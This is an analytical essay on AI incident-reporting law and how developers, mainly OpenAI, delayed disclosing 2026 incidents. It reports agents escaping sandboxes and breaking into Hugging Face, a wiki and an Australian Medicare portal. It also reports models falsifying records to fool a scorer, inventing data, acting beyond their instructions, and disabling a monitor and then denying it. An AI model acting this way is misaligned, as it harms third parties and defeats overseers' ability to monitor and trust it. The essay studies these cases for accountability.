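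The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response, but the root-cause analysis can come later. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted corrective measures, so the final report has no fixed due date while the developer is still working on a fix.

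Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this to EU data-breach rules, where a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

The Code requires developers to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including during testing and other development before a model goes on sale. Developers don't have to report near misses separately, but a report on a serious incident must include data on any near misses that seem connected to it.

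Cybersecurity breaches are harder to classify. The Code gives them a five-day deadline, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list them. That definition, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over competing readings.

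A developer could therefore argue that a break-in that causes no serious damage is not a serious incident. But a deadline for reporting cyberattacks would make no sense if developers did not have to report them, and the Code is supposed to be read in a way that serves its purpose of reducing systemic risk. This counterargument seems stronger to a non-lawyer. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle the question, because it covers only high-risk AI systems under a different article, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template for Article 55, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, but a template only helps a company that has already decided to report.

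### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises
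- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".

Deception is the only category that can apply when nobody has been harmed. It counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

California's AI law exempts deception from reporting only when it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer that lost control of a model during a test would still have to report it if somebody died. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore too broad in describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running in July. That test measured hacking ability, so the exclusion might not have covered even deception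 during it.

The law requires the state's reporting form to ask whether an incident involved internal use, and it requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. But an agent could break into a company's systems and cause weeks of repairs while doing far less than the $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident, but the office does not have to review their reports.

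New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers would have to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The law was not yet in force during any of the 2026 cases.

### OpenAI's disclosure policy

OpenAI published six case reports with its September policy. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe them:

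- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore developer messages.
- Models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invented missing data.
- A model looked for other people's exposed access keys and later made up earnings figures it could not retrieve.
- Models uploaded files to public websites on two occasions, to get citations or search results, without asking the user.
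- Models exchanged requests and answers between separate training samples through OpenAI's internal software store.
- Agents working together put a workbook online despite instructions to use only local files.

NDTV reports that OpenAI called these an initial set and not a comprehensive account of known cases.

When an OpenAI employee flags a case, safety and alignment staff choose one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It states no target for larger investigations, which take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it can hold back details for security or legal reasons, or to give others time to fix a flaw. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case can take it to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them.

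Fried and Sabin report the targets but not when the six or 12 days begin. The track names suggest that OpenAI starts counting when it decides how to handle a case, since staff can hardly call a case ready for disclosure before they have looked at it. If so, the targets don't limit the time between the first sighting and that decision.

According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered one of the September cases on 9 August, another on 9 July and at least two on 25 May. Publication took 38, 69 and 114 days respectively, so even the 12-day target would be a large improvement. One of the May discoveries appears to be a file upload from October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it, and a target that begins after discovery would not have shortened that delay.

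Cases involving third parties are likely to go on the track with no target. The Hugging Face attack, the wiki and the Medicare access probably all would have. An outside victim can justify more care over publication, but is also the best reason to set a deadline, at least for telling the victim privately.

### The October incidents

OpenAI soon had two new cases to report. On 3 October, according to Business Today, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was reviewing an internal chat channel under instructions not to send messages. It did not alert anyone to possibly misaligned behaviour because an alert would have broken that instruction. On 6 October, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring safeguard while working on a coding task, then denied doing so. OpenAI classified the incident as highly critical and found that it had affected no outside party. It updated its review system to block attempts to disable monitoring.

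Both cases became public around 20 October, 12 business days after the incident on Saturday 3 October and 10 after the one on 6 October (11 and 9 if OpenAI does not count the public holiday on 12 October). On this count, OpenAI met its 12-day target in both cases, even measured from the incident, the earliest possible start, but would have missed the six-day target in both. It is unclear which track OpenAI chose, though a minor investigation seems more likely for something it considered highly critical.

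This is much faster than the 38 to 114 days in the earlier cases. But OpenAI must have noticed both incidents within about two weeks, and it had no outside victims to consult. So the policy has worked reasonably well in the kind of case where it should be easiest to follow. Seeing how OpenAI handles an old break-in at another organisation would be more informative.

The Astra incident may also come closer to California's definition than the attack on Hugging Face does. Outside a test of deception, a model disabled monitoring and then gave a false answer about it. OpenAI could reply that the model gave the false answer only after disabling the monitor, so it did not use deception to disable it. OpenAI could also argue that removing one safeguard did not materially raise catastrophic risk. If the definition applies and OpenAI discovered the incident on the day it happened, its report to the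 state was due on 21 October. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI sent one.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic and Google signed the EU Code in 2025, so its deadlines apply to them too. Meta declined to sign, so it had not accepted the Code's specific deadlines, but the AI Act still required it to report serious incidents without undue delay. SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models whether or not they signed the Code.

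These commitments cover reporting to authorities, not to the public. The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported similar incidents months late.

That is a little unfair to Anthropic, because most of its delay came before it started looking. It published its first three incidents four business days after finding them, which would have met the fastest target OpenAI later set. Because it is unclear when Google became aware of the Gemini break-ins, outsiders cannot tell whether it missed the Code's five-day deadline.

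### The Hugging Face attack under the rules

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI knew by 20 July that its models were probably responsible, so the five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach expired on 25 July. It is unclear whether OpenAI met that deadline. The Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

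An attack on this scale was very likely a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI might still have argued that it owed no report, because the Act applies to models on the European market and most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model. But the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public, and under the Code a "model" can include versions with few or no safeguards.

The deadline for the final report is much less certain. If OpenAI resolved the incident on 29 July, when it shut down the remaining version of the model, the report was due by 27 September. If the incident remained unresolved until OpenAI adopted new monitoring and training methods, the deadline could be months later.

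California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. Deception can also trigger the duty to report, and agents did falsify records. But they apparently did so to fool the automatic scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether this subverted OpenAI's monitoring or materially raised catastrophic risk. If it did both, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the report was due on 4 August. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work is not done.

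### The German wiki under the rules

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* and Nolan both linked the wiki to the report that the Commission confirmed on 7 September. But Swissinfo's quotes from Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier do not identify the incident, and Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident, not the wiki one.

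The simplest explanation is that Regnier was asked about the wiki and answered about the Hugging Face report. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents. However, the spokesperson it cites confirmed only that there was no formal report on another case, RubyGems.

Whether OpenAI had to report the wiki incident is also disputed. The Next Web noted that the incident fits the Code's categories poorly, and Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the Act may not have required the report OpenAI filed. (Hennis writes for a company that sells compliance training.) Anyone could edit the wiki, and there is no public evidence of serious damage. However, Swissinfo reports that some agents tried to exploit security flaws in the site, which looks more like a cyberattack than unwanted posting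 does.

If this was a serious breach, and the staff who visited the wiki on 21 June understood what they saw, the report was due on 26 June. If it counted as serious harm to property, OpenAI had until 6 July. If the visitors did not understand what they saw, the deadline depends on when someone at OpenAI first did, which OpenAI has not made clear. The incident almost certainly does not meet California's definition, since nothing known about the wiki suggests catastrophic risk.

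Independent researchers say that in May OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, a software repository. OpenAI says its agents did harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. The AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. Even under a broader reading, whether OpenAI had to report the case would depend on facts that it is best placed to establish from its own records.

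### The Medicare portal under the rules

OpenAI had documented the Medicare access by 12 August. If the access was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's report to the AI Office was due by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia. The agent got into non-public parts of a government system, which supports calling the breach serious, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

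The victim's location adds some uncertainty because the Act exists to manage risks in Europe, although the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches includes no requirement about where the victim is. OpenAI could argue that a limited intrusion in Australia did not concern the AI Office, and the Commission could reply that an agent able to enter an Australian portal could enter a European one. California law probably imposed no duty, because the access apparently injured no one, caused no damage near the threshold, and involved no known deception of OpenAI.

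Even a fully compliant report might not have protected the portal, because neither the EU rules nor SB 53 required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. Under the EU rules, reports go to the AI Office and national authorities. Under SB 53, they go to a state office, or to another suitable authority in an emergency. An authority that received a report might have passed on a warning. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but a victim can't disclose a break-in it hasn't noticed, and Services Australia hadn't noticed this one.

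### How the clock can reward slow inquiry

Suppose agents from two developers break into similar companies on the same day. One developer has good monitoring and recognises the break-in two days later, so it must report under the Code by day seven. The other does not check its logs until day 54, so its deadline is day 59. Both can meet the five-day limit, but the second developer's victim may be exposed for 52 days longer. In the Medicare case, none of the time before detection would have counted towards OpenAI's deadline.

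A company can also gain time after someone notices an incident. Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement, so it may not have started if a security team has seen an intrusion but not connected it to a model. The Code does not define "aware", and SB 53 does not define "discovering". The start of the reporting period under either could therefore depend on whether an engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, or whether a manager or lawyer has to understand the incident first.

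The New York governor's office described the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline as running from a "determination", which gives a company even more control over timing. Staff could spend weeks deciding whether the facts meet the legal definition before the 72 hours begin. Privilege would make this hard to check, because the key discussions might take place with lawyers. The delay could be in good faith, since investigators often do not know early on how serious an incident is.

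The rules limit this advantage somewhat. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, and developers must look for incidents in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also keep relevant records before an incident occurs. A regulator could use these duties to challenge a company that avoided finding out. But the regulator would first have to learn of the incident, and in the wiki and RubyGems cases, it was independent researchers who made the incidents public.

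Starting the clock at the event would remove the advantage but might discourage developers from searching their old logs. Anthropic found a January incident in August because it was gathering old records. If the deadline had been 15 days after the event, Anthropic would already have been more than six months late when it found the incident, and reporting it would have meant admitting a violation.

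## What delay and leaks have done to accountability and trust

Late reporting does the most harm when the danger is still active. Agents made their last known attack on Hugging Face on 13 July 2026, and the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July. In those six days, agents that OpenAI was testing went on to compromise the company's own research infrastructure, and nobody at OpenAI had yet linked them to the Hugging Face break-in.

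### Harm during the delay

OpenAI had one clear chance to shorten those six days. On 17 July its staff read Hugging Face's public notice about an attack by an autonomous agent, but they asked only whether OpenAI's own data was safe. If someone had also checked the hacking tests OpenAI was running, responders might have stopped them two days sooner. That could have spared OpenAI some clean-up but would have done little for Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out.

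As far as is publicly known, the damage of 13 to 19 July fell mainly on the company that was slow to notice. In the Medicare case, the delay left someone else exposed, because the weakness in the portal stayed open throughout the 29 days when OpenAI knew of the access but had not told Services Australia. No public evidence suggests that anyone else used the weakness, but this is only mildly reassuring because the agency had not noticed the first intruder.

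### The California lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its operating company in San Francisco. It was the first suit by a state over the agents' attacks, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

Bonta relied on two kinds of claim that are much older than the state's AI law and do not depend on it. That law probably did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The first claim is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about how safely it tests models. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI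 as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's nuisance argument as a claim that the potential harm from unsafe testing exceeds its social value.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that it ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI accepts that some earlier warnings could have prompted a faster response, but it has not conceded that it knew it was endangering the public or that its statements about monitoring were misleading.

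In its complaint, the state says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on its own systems came first, and the contact over cancelled credentials followed a day later. The correction doesn't help OpenAI much, because on either account its agents had already been loose on the internet for more than a week.

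In its complaint against OpenAI, California says the company recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents.

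The 80 incidents may not all have been serious. Bonta's press release calls the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", but the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. The count might include both an agent that put a file on the wrong website and one that broke into another company. Some unpublished incidents may have had no victim outside OpenAI, and a company spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in October that it had notified affected organisations. Without a list, outsiders can't tell how many of the remaining incidents were cause for concern.

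The state had been trying to get such a list. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued about seven weeks later. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The office says it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

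OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both sides could be describing real events, because a company can give several briefings and still hand over few of the documents an investigator needs to check them. Whether OpenAI broke a legal duty depends on what the subpoenas demanded and what objections it raised.

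Pusateri also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives this some support, reporting testimony to Congress from groups including METR that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But the suit's first claim concerns an allegedly false statement about OpenAI's monitoring, which a weakness common to the industry would not excuse. And no other known case involved hundreds of agents attacking one company together.

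### What the state could win

California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's conduct and make the company return money or give up profits gained through unfair practices. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, so the total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. That is tiny compared with the $40 billion OpenAI received from SoftBank in 2025, according to Rijo's account of the complaint. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users (an invented figure), each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

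A court order could matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents. He also said the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other. Discovery could cover questions that OpenAI kept out of the METR and Redwood inquiry, such as why on-call staff let the June run continue. Legal privilege would still protect some conversations, and a settlement before trial could leave much of the evidence unseen.

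Bonta's office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. For staff at OpenAI, this is a much safer route than a newspaper.

### Questions from Congress and other governments

Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, according to Myrow. Such demands don't establish wrongdoing, but they can stop evidence from disappearing while officials decide what to do. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, is running an industry-wide inquiry that could take years. Myrow describes the inquiry as following the attack, but Axios reported in September that it was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the attack, which would mean other concerns prompted it.

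Officials have sometimes got the basic facts wrong. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack. The company's early wording, "pre-release model", may have contributed to the error.

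Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led 29 House Democrats who wrote to Altman on 10 August. Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* notes that they cited an earlier Reuters report about monitoring systems that had been disconnected during tests. That information probably came from someone inside OpenAI or close to it. If so, a leak led the lawmakers to a good question that they still needed OpenAI to answer.

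*Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the questions, including whether any model had left instructions to help a later one escape its constraints. OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. In a statement published by his office, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar called the reply insufficient, objecting that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for and that the investigation into the attack was too limited in scope. He also complained that Anthropic, which had received a separate letter, had not fully answered most of the questions.

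Casar could set deadlines but not enforce them. His party was in the minority, and Stanciuc points out that only Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, could make the chief executives testify under oath. The concern was bipartisan, as Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened his own inquiry into the breach in September. Constantin reports that by late October, 20 House Democrats wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on models until independent oversight existed. That request went well beyond disclosure, and suggests that they no longer thought the company's assurances were enough.

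Australia moved faster once it knew. Jason Kwon conceded that OpenAI had waited too long at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, 12 days after Albanese announced the Medicare breach. It was a rare admission about the delay rather than the break-in. The messages that the government later tabled revealed more than anything Casar obtained. They came from the government's own files, so parliament did not have to rely on OpenAI for them.

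None of these inquiries could begin while the incidents were secret. When Marles, the Australian deputy prime minister, met Altman on 1 September, he could not have asked about an intrusion his government had never heard of. Delay therefore postponed accountability for at least as long as it postponed publication, and the evidence may have got worse in the meantime. OpenAI had closed the main research model to further study by the time the first congressional letter arrived.

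### Trust among victims, staff and the public

The Australian government was angrier than Hugging Face, whose public reaction was fairly mild. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in an interview on 2 August that the attack "felt very weird and unprecedented to us", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. By then his company had spent almost two weeks comparing evidence with OpenAI.

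OpenAI warned Hugging Face much sooner than it warned Services Australia, so the difference in reactions is what one would expect if prompt notice preserves trust. But neither reaction is a measurement of trust, since a technology company that works with AI developers may have business reasons to be polite, while a government must answer to voters.

The evidence about staff is also indirect. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), and Korbak has said that former colleagues are afraid to. The state's allegation is unproven, and Korbak is a former employee whom OpenAI dismissed. More than 1,100 technology workers, including some at OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for managing the pace of AI development. The letter shows that many of them were worried,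 but not that slow investigations were the reason, and Anthropic's chief executive also signed it. Anonymous surveys from before and after the October dismissals, asking staff whether they would report an incident, would be much better evidence, but no company appears to have published any.

No published poll appears to isolate the effect of delayed disclosure on public trust in AI developers either. General opinion of OpenAI would be a poor substitute. Eight states sued the company in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, and the families of Tumbler Ridge were already in the news. A fall in OpenAI's reputation could therefore have little to do with Hugging Face or the wiki. A useful poll would describe the same incident to comparable groups but vary the disclosure date.

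### Whether it helps to disclose first

Psychologists have run experiments of roughly this kind in other settings, on what they call "stealing thunder": revealing damaging information about yourself before an opponent can. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, gave mock jurors versions of the same case that differed in who revealed the damaging fact. Jurors judged a side less harshly when its own lawyer raised the fact first. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), in *Stealing Thunder*, found that people rated a company as more credible, and its crisis as less severe, when the company announced the crisis itself than when someone else did.

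The advantage may not last if people recognize the tactic. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited*, found that the advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used the tactic on them. California does much the same when it calls OpenAI's published accounts "self-serving".

These experiments support announcing an incident before a journalist or victim does, but they apply only loosely to AI developers. Participants read or heard about one event, usually in a single sitting, and had no history with the company. The public has heard about many incidents, some announced by OpenAI and others exposed by outsiders. The experiments also varied who spoke first but not how long the speaker had known. In the Medicare case, the affected government made the announcement, but much of the anger was about OpenAI's silence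 before that. Even if OpenAI had announced the incident first, in September, it would have had to explain its weeks of silence since August.

OpenAI faced harsh criticism over the wiki incident, which others exposed, and a lawsuit centred on the Hugging Face incident, where it identified its own models. The Hugging Face incident did far more damage, so we can learn little about the value of coming forward by comparing the reactions.

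### What other developers could have fixed sooner

The best evidence that disclosure helps other developers comes from Anthropic. Two days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic began the search that found its first three break-ins. It already had the records but had no particular reason to search them before then.

OpenAI could have given Anthropic a reason to start its search earlier. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If OpenAI had warned other developers privately in the first days of June, and Anthropic had reacted as it did in July, the search would have started about seven weeks earlier. A company broken into in April might then have learned of the break-in in June, and any later break-in through the same misconfigured tests might not have happened.

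This is probably too optimistic. OpenAI's staff did not understand what they had seen in May, so any warning would have been vague, and news of odd agent behaviour is less alarming than news of an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also let its own test continue after the 27 June alert, which was more specific than anything a competitor could have told it, so a shortage of warnings was not the main problem, at least at OpenAI.

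Google's case could matter more if the company knew early. If it had found its May break-ins by June and told others how its test had failed, OpenAI would have had a concrete reason to check its own sandbox before restarting the hacking evaluation on 7 July. Any warning would have come too late if Google only found out in August. Outsiders can't judge how much its silence mattered without knowing when it discovered the break-ins.

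Other developers also had to wait for the investigation to learn some lessons. They did not learn until late August that a small group of seemingly impossible tasks had dominated the agents' discussions. A team running a similar test could have used this finding immediately, by removing such tasks or watching them more closely. It is unclear when OpenAI first noticed the pattern, so some of the 36 days between its first statement and its report may have been unavoidable.

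### Whether punishment teaches companies to look less

Disclosing incidents can also hurt a company. Much of California's case rests on what OpenAI itself found and reported. The state cites the 80 losses of control that OpenAI counted and the Medicare access that OpenAI found in its own logs. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the complaint uses OpenAI's October report of agents disabling monitoring and a later research paper in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that if the company doesn't count its incidents, prosecutors can't quote the total.

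Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. It published its first three incidents within a week of finding them, but Casar still called its response insufficient, in much the same words he used for OpenAI. Publishing quickly did not earn the company a gentler reception from him, though his complaint about the unanswered questions was fair.

California is suing OpenAI over unsafe tests and allegedly misleading statements, and it also complains that the company withheld information. If OpenAI had published all 80 cases as it found them, the state would have had a weaker claim that the company misled anyone. Pressure seems to have produced more disclosure in the short run. OpenAI published its reporting framework and six cases 12 days after outsiders exposed the wiki.

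More reports don't prove that companies are searching harder for incidents, because a developer can publish every incident it knows about while quietly cutting back the reviews that find new ones.

A developer could have a strong financial reason not to look for incidents. Suppose its logs hold 10 unknown incidents, and it must pay a $1 million penalty for each one it finds and reports. A full search would lead to $10 million in penalties. If it never searches, outsiders will discover two of the 10. Even if searching were free, the penalty for each of those two would have to be $5 million for not searching to be as expensive as searching. If outsiders would find only one in 100 such incidents, the penalty for each incident they found would have to be 100 times the penalty for one the developer reported itself.

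The wiki incident was among the easier ones to detect because the agents left thousands of public edits, whereas nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare access. When incidents are that hard to notice, fines for the cases that come to light are unlikely to persuade a developer to search its logs if it would rather not know about them.

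## Procedures proposed to reduce delay and the need for leaks

If fines do little to persuade a developer to search its logs, another approach is to decide in advance what happens after an incident. Most of the procedures below take a decision away from managers when they have the most reason to delay it. A developer could adopt several of them without a new law, but a US investigation board that can compel evidence would need an act of Congress.

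### Reports in stages

OpenAI said it stayed silent towards Services Australia because it wanted to finish its investigation first. Staged reporting removes that reason for delay. The first report gives early facts, later ones add interim findings, and only the last has to establish the causes.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for incident reports. An outside body gives each incident a number, so that readers can link later reports to the first. The company marks dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown, and describes what the system did separately from what may have caused it. The first report needs to include only what a company can reasonably supply early on, such as which system was involved, how people were using it and what kind of harm it did.

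The EU Code already requires developers to send officials updates and a final report. Publishing these would be harder, since staff would have to write for the public during a crisis and later correct their mistakes publicly. Early findings may also be wrong, as OpenAI's first account of its agents' motive was, but the template's labels would warn readers of that.

The template sets no deadlines, so a company could file a first report and delay the rest. The accompanying monitoring guidelines cover only systems already in use. Most of the 2026 incidents happened in training or testing, so a regulator would have to extend the guidelines to cover them.

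### Automatic preservation of logs and models

Evidence can disappear when staff rebuild a system, when a storage period runs out or when a company restricts access to a model. Under an automatic preservation rule, the company would keep records by default and stop deletion as soon as anyone opened an incident, so nobody would need to decide in the first hours whether the event was serious enough to justify keeping them.

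Ezell and colleagues want developers to store all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including those of the software around the model, for a set period that they can extend. Developers would keep records longer for risky uses, such as agents with access to people's accounts. They would also log the changes in each new version of a model, including changes to its training data and methods, so that investigators could check whether a recent update had introduced the problem.

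If the default retention period is too short, a developer may delete the records of an incident before documenting it. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days unless it detected a violation of its policies. That rule did not cover internal tests. But if OpenAI had applied a 30-day limit to the run that entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, it would have deleted the transcript by 19 July, more than three weeks before its security team documented the access.

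Sidhu and colleagues add that logs should reveal any later tampering. Such logs would not have exposed the false entries in the Hugging Face transcripts if those entries were already false when stored. Investigators would need a second record that the agent could not influence, such as a log of network traffic kept on another machine. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked whether anyone had collected network logs from its test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Reviewing the logs is as important as collecting them, since an unread log preserves evidence but does not speed up detection.

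Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators on-site access to the models or a purpose-built connection, so they can run the exact version involved and, in serious cases, examine its internal workings. That would have let the team at OpenAI test its explanations on the main model instead of inferring them from transcripts.

Storage costs money, and a collection of complete logs and misbehaving models would be an attractive target for thieves. Logs of customers' activity also raise serious privacy problems. These are good reasons to encrypt the material, limit who can open it, and keep customers' records for less time than records of internal tests, but they are weaker reasons to delete evidence from a test that involved no customers.

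### Access terms agreed before an incident

OpenAI and METR agreed terms on 29 July, 10 days after the alert that started OpenAI's investigation. The negotiation took little time. More importantly, OpenAI set the scope when it may already have known about the May sighting, which fell outside the dates it chose. Signing terms before any incident would prevent a company from shaping them to avoid a particular embarrassment.

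Such an agreement would name the investigators and specify which records, staff and models they could access, how quickly the company must respond and who pays. The investigators would have to keep people available for an emergency that might not happen, and the company would have to vet them in advance.

There is no standard contract for evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the rules on their access, reporting or funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The same rule seems right for incident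 investigations, because an adviser with a large contract elsewhere in the company has more to lose from a harsh finding than METR does.

Nobody can predict what evidence an unusual incident will require, which is a reason to set broad terms with a short list of exceptions rather than wait. Under such terms, OpenAI could still have refused to let investigators run its main model, but it would have had to cite a written exception and give a reason.

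Some outside evaluators will never have an agreement with the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours, which legally protect third-party evaluators who test systems in good faith. A safe harbour does not give evaluators access to company records, but it could make it less risky for them to look for problems from outside.

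### A neutral decision on disputed redactions

The November terms that thezvi quotes allow Apollo to warn readers about a redaction. As Apollo describes them, though, the terms don't assign anyone to decide whether the redaction was justified.

A neutral decision-maker, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could privately read the report with and without the company's proposed cuts and rule on them within a few days. Judges already do something similar when the parties to a lawsuit disagree about whether a document is privileged. A quick ruling would address both delay and censorship, because an investigator who wants to publish soon otherwise has a reason to accept a bad cut instead of arguing for weeks. It would also give staff less reason to leak a passage that they think the company removed to protect itself.

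The fee would be small compared with the $400,000 of computing credits that the August investigation used. A more serious problem is that a judge may not see why a harmless-looking sentence would help a competitor. The company would therefore have to explain the harm to the adviser, and the ruling could allow a paraphrase or a delay instead of choosing between publication and removal. Privileged material would need separate treatment, because showing it to an outsider could weaken the company's claim to withhold it from courts.

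### A protected channel to the board and the regulator

At OpenAI, the people running the July repairs did not hear about the May sighting, and Reuters reported a dispute over a wider search.

A protected channel would let an employee send one report to the company's board and the regulator at the same time. California law already protects some reports to each. The joint channel would add a shared record, with a date and a deadline for a reply, so neither recipient could later deny knowing about the report. It would also bypass anyone who was blocking the inquiry.

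Many companies publish little about how staff can raise concerns. Sidhu and colleagues compared 11 developers' safety frameworks and found that four explicitly described ways for staff to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. Five, including those of Google DeepMind and Meta, did not mention any, though these companies' internal rules may be better than their public ones. Bommasani and colleagues treat clear whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to learn what developers do not publish.

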